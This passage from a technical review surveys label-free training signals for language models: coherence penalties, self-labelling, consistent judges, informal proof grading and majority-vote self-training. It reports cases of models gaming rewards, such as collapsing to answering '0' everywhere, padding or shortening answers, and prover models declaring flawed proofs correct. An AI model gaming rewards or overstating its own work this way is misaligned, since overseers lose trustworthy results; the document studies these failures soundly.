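One repair has an advantage. The table gives the squared error of each pair of prices, which is the sum of each price's squared distance from the truth (1 or 0).

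| "Fish", "not fish" | Error if whales are fish | Error if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5 (original) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Changing only one price reduces the error in one case but increases it in the other. Moving both prices by the same amount, to 0.6 and 0.4, reduces the error in either case. Dragonevskiy extends an older theorem to show that moving to the nearest coherent probabilities always reduces the squared error, whatever the truth is. The guaranteed improvement is small, though. In this example, the error falls by only 0.02, and the model still gives fish the higher probability.

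The betting test also differs from $\phi$ in what it encourages. A model that prices a statement at 0.7 and its negation at 0.3 is coherent. But if it answers yes or no to each separately, with those probabilities, it says yes to both 21% of the time and no to both another 21%. A reward for consistent yes-or-no answers would therefore push the model towards certainty, while a penalty on incoherent probabilities lets it stay uncertain.

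*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty that needs no answer key, and Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured it. Their measure is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked:

$$\ell_\infty(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The model's price for event $i$ is $p_i$, the bettor's stake on it is $b_i$ (negative for a bet against it), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The bettor's best plan against the whale prices is to sell half a ticket of each kind, collecting 0.6 and paying out 0.5 for a profit of 0.1. This profit equals the amount each price has to move to reach 0.6 and 0.4.

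Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models how likely a stock's return on the next day was to fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38, which add up to 0.78, but gave the range that covered both 0.82. Someone betting against such inconsistent probabilities can guarantee a profit. This profit averaged 0.002 against the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 against the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant remarks, such as one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent.

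When the same model saw all 14 questions about a stock at once, the contradictions almost disappeared. It can evidently make coherent forecasts when it sees the related questions together, which suggests that training could teach it to consider them unprompted. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but that doesn't mean coherence made them accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by 150% is perfectly coherent. They recommend their measure as a training reward but did not train a model with it.

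Dragonevskiy trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on a target that combined a score for answering factual questions, a penalty equal to 0.3 times the profit a bettor could guarantee against the model, and a squared-error penalty on statements known to be true or false. Across ten runs, the median profit from betting on a statement and its negation was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 after training on the factual questions alone. The profit from betting on the same statement in a Russian and an English format fell from 0.116 to 0.041. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without the two penalties, a difference well within the variation between runs.

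Training with the known answers but without the bettor left the profit between formats at 0.137. Known answers for some statements therefore did not make the model treat the two formats alike on others, which supports comparing answers directly. When the known answers were dropped and the bettor kept, half the runs in an earlier set collapsed into uninformative or untrue answers. This evidence comes from one small model and simple statements, and the same settings were less reliable at seven billion parameters.

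### Labels that predict one another

Early consistency methods such as BeliefBank (2021) and ConCoRD (2022) corrected a language model's contradictory answers while the model was in use, without changing its parameters. BeliefBank gave the model a memory of its beliefs, and ConCoRD used a second model that recognises when one sentence implies or contradicts another.

Contrast-consistent search, also from 2022, used a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal numbers into a probability. It trained the probe so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation would add up to 1. The method can't determine which of the two is true, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout satisfies this requirement equally well. Many features of a text other than its truth can also satisfy it.

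Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization or ICM, has a model label a set of examples without any outside help and then trains the model on its own labels. It looks for labels that predict one another. If "bats are mammals" and "dogs are mammals" carry the label "true" and "sharks are mammals" carries "false", a pretrained model can guess the label for "dolphins are mammals". With scrambled labels it would have little to go on. Mutual predictability measures this over the whole set $D$:

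$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Each term is the log of the probability that the model gives to label $y_i$ of example $x_i$ when it sees all the other examples with their labels. Giving every example the same label would also score well, so ICM subtracts a count of contradictions:

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \sum_i \sum_j c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j)$$

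where $c$ is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 if not. The rules behind $c$ are very simple. Two different answers to the same question can't both be right, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A.

Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM builds one step by step. It starts with eight random labels and repairs any contradictions. At each step it picks an example, preferring unlabelled ones that are logically related to examples it has already labelled, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels. If that creates a contradiction, ICM tries every consistent combination of labels for the two conflicting examples and keeps the one with the best score. This lets it correct an earlier mistake when a new, correct label contradicts it.

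ICM always keeps a change that raises $U$. It sometimes keeps one that lowers $U$, so that the search doesn't get stuck early, but the probability of this shrinks as the search goes on. With the published settings, ICM keeps a change that lowers $U$ by 5 points 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time at the thousandth. It needed two to four steps per label on average.

Wen and colleagues compared models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on the labels supplied with each dataset. They used Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the misconceptions and the replies. The scores for contrast-consistent search are those it gets if someone picks the better of the two possible directions.

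| Task | Supplied labels | ICM's labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

For the replies, each supplied label was a single crowd worker's judgement, and ICM did better than those labels. In the blog task, five paid annotators reached only about 60% accuracy, so a model trained on their labels would have learned from people who were worse at the task than it was. Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good, so they reran the experiment on copies of the data without the labels, and one member of the team reproduced it with separate code.

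They also tried ICM on a commercial scale. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with better scores for chat and safety and worse ones for maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, not from people. In a direct test of the reward models used in training, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the one trained on ICM labels.

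Logical consistency contributed less to these results than ICM's name suggests. Each contradiction lowers the score by 2 points, since the double sum counts each pair twice. At the starting value of $\alpha = 50$, raising one label's probability from 50% to 52% offsets this. Without the consistency checks, performance on misconceptions fell only moderately, but on the helpfulness task ICM almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability with most of the success. ICM is therefore good evidence that what a pretrained model has already learned about a concept can replace human labels, but weaker evidence for logical rules as a training signal.

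ICM works only for concepts that are already salient to the model. In one test, the "better" poem of each pair was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing because coherence could not reveal an arbitrary preference. The results are also in some doubt because the benchmarks may have been in Llama's training text, which is not public, although the pretrained models scored close to chance on them before ICM.

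### Judges that apply many rules

Developers increasingly use language models to judge whether another model's reply breaks a rule or which of two replies is better. These verdicts often become rewards, so contradictions among them carry over into training. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to agree with their own present and past verdicts. This raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 when it was trained on human labels. This kind of agreement is statistical, because the method compares repeated verdicts on the same pair of replies.

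Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, study a strictly logical relation in which a reply that breaks one rule in a set also breaks the set. They gave six judge models 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave, and asked about each rule separately and then about all of them together. In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this reply broke the rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the whole set.

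Such contradictions were common and nearly always in the lenient direction. If "yes, violated" counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, the verdict on the set should equal the highest verdict on any single rule. The two differed in roughly 10–30% of cases with two rules and 40–80% with all 57.

Liao and colleagues then trained one of the judges, Gemma-4-31B, with GRPO. Before training, they asked it about each rule twice in every scenario. The main reward for a verdict on the whole set is the estimated probability that it matches the verdict implied by those separate answers. For example, in a set of three rules, the judge might have answered "yes" and "no" on the first, "no" twice on the second, and "no" and "unsure" on the third. The chance that at least one rule gets a "yes" is ½, so the verdict "yes" gets a reward of 0.5. The chance that every rule gets a "no" is ½ × 1 × ½, so "no" gets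 0.25, and "unsure" gets the remaining 0.25. The model also gets smaller rewards for following the format, and a penalty discourages it from changing its verdicts on single rules to make them fit its verdict on the set.

On 500 new scenarios, the inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of those on single rules. It also reasoned at greater length. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, also became much more consistent after the same training, but by answering "yes" to almost everything.

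Small error rates can explain that outcome. If a judge wrongly flags each rule 2% of the time, and independently, it will flag at least one of 57 rules in 68% of harmless cases. Training the overall verdict to match the single-rule verdicts then makes it repeat those false alarms. Liao and colleagues say that training the single-rule verdicts to fit the overall one would be equally valid. As with the two whale prices, consistency doesn't determine which should change.

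Some of the contradictions came from the rules themselves. When an automated procedure rewrote the rules to specify which ones take priority, the untrained Gemma judge became consistent in about a fifth of the 500 scenarios and became inconsistent in 4%.

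## The case for learning from text and grading proofs informally

Language models can judge both replies and mathematical proofs, and the proofs don't have to be in Lean. Many developers therefore see no need for a formal training target. Their models learn from text and write arguments in ordinary language, which a person or another model grades to determine the reward.

Text covers far more than any formal library. Mathlib covers only mathematics, and it lacks much of modern mathematics. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives the example of the Hodge conjecture in geometry. A textbook can state the conjecture in a sentence, but a recent formal statement needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, which lacked the necessary definitions. Such gaps make a failed check hard to interpret. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge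 for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a system translates an answer into Lean and finds no proof, the answer may be wrong, or it may be right but beyond what the system can formalise.

Formal training also depends on text, since leading Lean provers start out as language models. Advocates of formal training accept this and disagree only about how to train the models after they have learned from text.

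A model can also grade work that has no exact check, such as creative writing. But Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the grader's scores are only a proxy for what developers want, and that a model in training can exploit a reward more easily when less independent evidence supports it.

### How a model learns to grade its own proofs

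The simplest informal reward in mathematics compares a final answer with an answer key. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so this reward would reinforce an invalid method. It also doesn't work for problems that ask for a proof.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key with a trained grader. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained a language model to list a proof's faults and score the proof. The model's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the mathematicians' score and $s'$ is the model's.

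This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it assumes what it is supposed to prove. A grader that gives it 0 for an imaginary division by zero still earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians score the grader's analyses too, and trained a second grader to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. The first grader's reward became

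$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 if not, $R_{\text{score}}$ is the old reward, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second grader's score for the analysis. Because this is a product, the right score now earns nothing if the second grader rejects the reasons for it. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The second grader did this measuring, though, and training had rewarded the first grader for pleasing it.

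The next step was to use the grader to reward a model that writes proofs. When asked to assess its own work, such a model tended to declare it correct, even when the grader easily found faults. Shao and colleagues therefore had it write a proof followed by an analysis of that proof, and rewarded both:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z)$$

Here $R_Y$ is the grader's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is the reward for the self-assessment, which depends on how close the model's score is to the grader's and on how good its analysis is. If the analysis gets full marks, the rewards are:

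| Grader's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that writes a worthless proof earns a reward of 0.24 if it admits the proof is worthless and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. A correct proof always earns more than an admission of faults, so the model does best by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

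As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and mathematicians needed longer to label them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling too. The grader analyses each new proof many times, and a vote among further checks decides whether the faults it reports are real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no fault is confirmed, it gets 1, and unclear cases go to people or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. It can't expose an error that every check misses, and a majority-vote reward has the same weakness.

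For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best 64 proofs using their analyses, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. If each check independently has a 10% chance of catching a subtle error, all 64 will miss it about 0.1% of the time, but repeating the check doesn't help if no check can catch the error.

The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Mathematicians graded the solutions, so the scores are good evidence that the model writes valid proofs. They don't show how much of its performance came from training and how much from the long search.

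### Gold medals in ordinary language

Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO in July, four months before DeepSeekMath-V2. Each solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Only 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher, according to Scientific American.

Google's system was a version of Gemini Deep Think. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and that the Olympiad's coordinators marked them. The year before, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had needed two to three days of computing to score 28 points. Google trained Gemini with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints, and let it explore several solutions at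 once. The comparison favours the informal approach, but Gemini also benefited from another year of general progress.

OpenAI's model worked without tools or internet access, and three former medallists had to agree on each mark. Willison (2025) quotes several of the researchers in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Alexander Wei credits general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer thinking. Noam Brown mentions new techniques for "hard-to-verify tasks" but doesn't describe them. Sébastien Bubeck calls the model "a next-word prediction machine", which leaves out the reinforcement learning. Neither company explained in these announcements how it had graded proofs during training, so DeepSeekMath-V2 explains much more fully how such training can work.

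In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get full marks at the Olympiad (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei announced the same score, which only seven of the 666 contestants achieved (InternetUA, 2026, *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*). An investor tried the problems on four other systems and reported full marks for all of them, including one from Axiom Math, which is committed to formal proof. The Olympiad no longer helps to decide between formal proof and general language models, because companies taking either approach now reach the maximum score.

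### How good a grader has to be

A grader can be somewhat inaccurate and still be useful in training. The update rule GRPO compares attempts within a group, so it gives the same result if the grader marks every attempt 0.1 too low. *QED-Nano* (2026), which describes a small model that writes proofs, therefore chose its grader by how well it reproduced the differences between attempts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did about as well as the alternatives and cost much less.

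Partial marks can also help when all eight attempts at a theorem fail and the model learns nothing from Lean's verdicts. If a grader gives 0.5 to two near misses and 0 to the other six, the near misses get an advantage of +1.73, the same as two accepted proofs would get.

Accepting wrong proofs does more damage. Suppose a model can prove a theorem once in 900 attempts, and its grader accepts every correct proof but also 1% of the wrong ones. In 900 attempts, the grader will accept one correct proof and about nine wrong ones. If a wrong proof is the only one accepted in a group of eight, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. Lean would have rejected all eight proofs, so the model would have learned nothing from that group, which is better.

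Current graders make such mistakes. People reviewed 50 grades that a model had given to proofs for *ComBench* (2026), a set of olympiad combinatorics problems. They accepted 45, had minor disagreements with four and rejected one. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for producing deceptive proofs in bulk and a grader that reduced grading error by 14% compared with the previous best.

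*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate checks. If the checks are independent, a wrong proof that passes each one half the time is accepted only 0.4% of the time, but a correct proof that passes each one 95% of the time is accepted only 66% of the time. The procedure scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that falls with both kinds of error, well above GPT-5.5. It is useful for training but much less reliable than Lean's kernel.

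### Informal proofs of open problems

Research problems are a harder test, because there may be no known solution to compare with. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten of them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". OpenAI at first thought one attempt was probably correct, but reconsidered after experts criticized it.

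On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers containing an internal model's results on 372 open problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) add in *On mass-produced math* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a wide strip where nobody had been able to rule them out.

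That result has a Lean proof. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, though the code doesn't always state the paper's main theorem. The others relied on informal argument alone. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning from the release's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and the construction that two other papers took from it. OpenAI withdrew all three, none of which had Lean code. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs.

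These withdrawals are weak statistical evidence for Lean, because all three came from a single error and 55% of all the papers lacked Lean code anyway. A stronger reason to credit Lean is that nobody could have completed a Lean proof containing the mistake.

The withdrawals also don't show that informal proof is unreliable. Three withdrawals and 14 repairs are few among 722 papers, but they include only the problems people found in four days. Errors can also spread when new papers build on one another. For example, the release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that this proof depends on two other new papers in the release.

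Reviewers have had more time to check ten earlier results that OpenAI published on 1 August, all of which have Lean proofs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, summarise 18 assessments of the written versions, which found no confirmed, substantive error in a main result. But one reviewer found parts of a proof about Ehrhart's volume conjecture too compressed to check completely. The two auditors helped write the assessments, so their summary isn't independent.

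One assessment wrongly reported an error in a proof about quantum games. A formula in the proof gave the probability of failure, indicated by a bar over a letter. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to give the probability of success. The objection was correct for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after checking the original. People who check proofs by reading them can also make mistakes, even when their mathematics is right.

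### What proofs are for

Some philosophers and mathematicians deny that formal correctness is what makes a proof valuable. They oppose the Standard View that an informal proof justifies a theorem only if mathematicians could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to serve mathematicians' purposes.

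Machine checking is not a sufficient training target because a correct proof can be worthless. Lean will accept a proof that 48,271 + 1 = 48,272, and proofs of endless similar statements that teach nobody anything. Weatherall and Wolfson say that mathematicians want to understand structures, and that a good definition often helps more than another theorem. They also discuss a 1999 thought experiment in which Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought it would doom mathematics, because new concepts and methods come from the search for proofs. In a related protest, the Association for Human Mathematics wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (*AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents*, 2026).

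Formal correctness is not necessary either, because failed proofs can be fruitful. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was wrong, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken built on its method when they proved the theorem in 1976. Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that mathematicians can usually formalise a good proof because logicians designed formal systems to fit the arguments that mathematicians already accepted.

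Defenders of the Standard View can accept much of this. Kempe supplied a method, but the theorem stayed unproved for almost a century, and mathematicians learned that it was unproved only because someone noticed his error. Jody Azzouni argues that mathematicians agree so well about which proofs are correct because those proofs indicate that formal ones exist. Jiang and colleagues argue more narrowly that an AI model's critique of a proof is weaker evidence than a proof assistant's check.

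Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, takes a position between the two in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and claims to know a theorem only after studying its proof. But relying on a human referee or DeepSeek's grader is also an appeal to authority, and Lean is a better authority on whether each step follows.

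The philosophical objection to training on formal proofs applies equally to DeepSeekMath-V2, whose grader gives full marks to any complete and rigorous proof, however dull. Informal proofs do have the advantage that people can read and learn from them. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the graders found most of Gemini's solutions easy to follow. Mathematicians are already using ideas from OpenAI's August results, although Rav's argument assumed that automated provers could not produce new ideas. One of those results constructs a non-sofic group, a kind of infinite group that nobody had known to exist. Sienicki and Sienicki report that other mathematicians used the ideas behind that construction in two later papers to find new examples.

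## Whether agreement or consistency alone leads to truth

DeepSeekMath-V2's grader was trained on mathematicians' marks. A majority-vote reward uses only the model's own answers, so it is the most direct test of whether agreement can lead a model to the truth. Logical consistency is a stricter requirement, but researchers have tested majority voting much more thoroughly.

### How a vote becomes a reward

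Zuo and colleagues call their method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because it trains a model on a test's questions, without the answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Solutions that match the label earn the reward. To save computing, the GRPO update uses only 32 of the 64 solutions. Each time a question comes up again, the updated model writes 64 new solutions, and their most common answer becomes the new label. For the AIME, training went through the questions 80 times.

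Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that improved so much on the AIME, also went from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After training, its single answers were right more often than its majority answers had been before. The method didn't always help. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on the AIME.

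Even when the vote picks a wrong label, most of the rewards can be correct. Suppose that ten of the 64 answers agree on a wrong number, four are right, and the other 50 are wrong and all different. The vote rewards the ten and gives the four nothing, but it also correctly gives the 50 nothing, so 78% of the rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The high percentage is misleading, however, because most of the remaining reward errors are rewards for wrong answers, as *TRUER*, a study from November 2026, found. In the example, all ten answers that receive a reward of 1 are wrong.

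In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also dispute the lucky-hit account. They trained a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the 2024 AIME. Training on votes raised its score from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training on the true answers raised it to 62.7%. The second figure overstates the benefit of the true answers, because the model could memorise them. But with votes, the model's agreement with itself rose sharply and its accuracy stalled at about step 125, when there was hardly any disagreement left to learn from.

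### Where repeated voting leads

TTRL's first author was also part of a team that worked out what happens to a single question after many votes. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the winning answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if training took full advantage of one vote, the new probability would be

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{kp}{kp + (1 - p)}$$

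Here $k$ is greater than 1, and it is larger when training penalizes drifting from an earlier version of the model less. Each vote multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $k$. Real training takes only one step towards $p_{\text{new}}$ before the next vote, so it moves more slowly in the same direction. The theorem assumes that the same answer keeps winning and that every update makes it more likely. Under these assumptions, the model ends up always giving the answer that was most likely at the start.

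Take a model that is right 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60%. Among 64 answers, the wrong one wins 93% of votes and the right one 4%, with ties in the rest. If the wrong answer wins every time and $k = 2$, the probabilities are:

| Votes so far | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |
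| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Now suppose the model is still right 40% of the time but spreads the other 60% over twenty wrong answers, at 3% each. The right answer wins practically every vote and climbs to 100%. The model starts out equally accurate in both cases, so the outcome of voting depends on whether some wrong answer is more common than the right one.

*Co-RL* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for questions with two possible answers. Accuracy rises when it is above one half and falls when it is below. At exactly one half it stays the same, but any disturbance moves it away. The paper proposes that different models label questions for each other, so that a model that is right 40% of the time can learn from one that is right 70% of the time. But the stronger model learns from the weaker model's votes at the same time.

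He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward based on its confidence in its own solution instead of on a vote. Their theory predicts the same outcome for both rewards. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. In two it switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and in one it switched from right to wrong.

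### Long runs that collapsed

When a model is trained on many questions at once and rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers, it can get the highest possible reward by giving the same answer to every question, because that answer is always the majority.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 competition problems, with 32 answers to each, and tested it on other problems. At first it improved as fast as a copy trained on the true answers. After 400–600 steps its accuracy began to fall, while the copy kept improving. At about the same time, the reward jumped, and the model was now writing almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem.

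The model peaked at about three quarters of the copy's final score, so stopping training at that point keeps much of the gain. But Shafayat and colleagues recommend choosing when to stop by using a small set of problems with known answers, which is still an outside check.

Rewarding agreement alone can train a model to discard correct answers it is still able to derive, as *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, the most common answer was treated as correct, and the first eight were used for training. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846 it was answering "0" to every question. On a problem about the amount of sugar needed for a solution, its working correctly arrived at 68.4 grams, and on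 one about the top speed of a wheel, its working contained the right formula. Both solutions still gave "0" as the final answer and received the full reward, because all the other solutions had given "0" too.

Better settings delay the collapse but don't prevent it. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards that need no labels (votes and four measures of the model's confidence) and tuned four settings for each. The model eventually got worse under nearly every combination, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps. One confidence reward was the probability of the whole text, which shrinks with every added token, so the model's answers became too short. Two others averaged confidence over the tokens, and the model padded its answers with repetition.

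The number of training problems mattered more. In 600-step runs with majority votes, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but those trained on 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues suspect that a model can memorise an answer to each of a few problems without changing much else. In support, they found that training on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its starting point as training on 32. Stability on small training sets may partly explain why TTRL did so well, since each AIME has only a few dozen problems.

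### Why wrong votes can still help

The theorem about a single question can't explain everything that happens in training. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained it with those answers as labels. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right. Yet the model got better at other problems from two American competitions, the AIME and the AMC.

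Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Training sums the changes computed from a whole batch of questions, 256 in their main experiment, and applies the total to parameters that all the questions share. In a batch of 64 or more, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect by itself, and the effect of many wrong labels depends on whether their errors add up.

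Each error is a vector, with a size and a direction. If 64 errors of equal size point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is only about eight times as long as one error ($\sqrt{64}$). If they all point the same way, the sum is 64 times as long. The useful part of the update has a shared direction, because the habits that help with one maths problem tend to help with others. As the batch gets larger, it therefore grows faster than the sum of scattered errors, however many labels are wrong, but no faster than the sum of errors that share a direction.

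Wilson and colleagues compared the update from votes with the update from true answers on five models with up to eight billion parameters. After correcting for chance differences between batches, they found that the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In the first batch of their main run, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from votes still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

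They then reversed some of the true rewards on purpose. In one version they chose the rewards at random. In the other they followed a rule, reversing the rewards of the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones. The table shows the cosine of the angle between the resulting update and the correct one, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they conflict. (Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.)

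| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

This is strong evidence that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Rahman and colleagues got a compatible result when they replaced true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of labels wrong, although Llama models got worse with 50% wrong.

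Training on majority votes also corrected some wrong majorities on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the starting model's majority was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training on other problems, the majority was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as chance would produce. Across all of MATH-500, training on votes raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from training on true answers, but it raised the accuracy of the majority answer by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9. The model mostly learned from votes to give its majority answer more reliably.

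I would not read these results as contradicting the collapses.

The training runs lasted only 20 steps and used one Qwen model, and Qwen models sometimes improve even when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured most closely, errors were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Answering "0" to everything is an extreme case of a shared error. Unlike a fixed wrong label, a vote can reward that habit on every question, because the model's own answers set the label.

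### Keeping the right answer in play

An obvious way to prevent collapse is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large that reward has to be. They start with a simplified case of one question with ten possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a second term pulls the model towards giving all ten answers equally often. If the weight of that term is below 0.10, the model settles on one answer. Above 0.28, it ends up giving all ten equally often. In between, the outcome depends on the model's initial probabilities for the answers.

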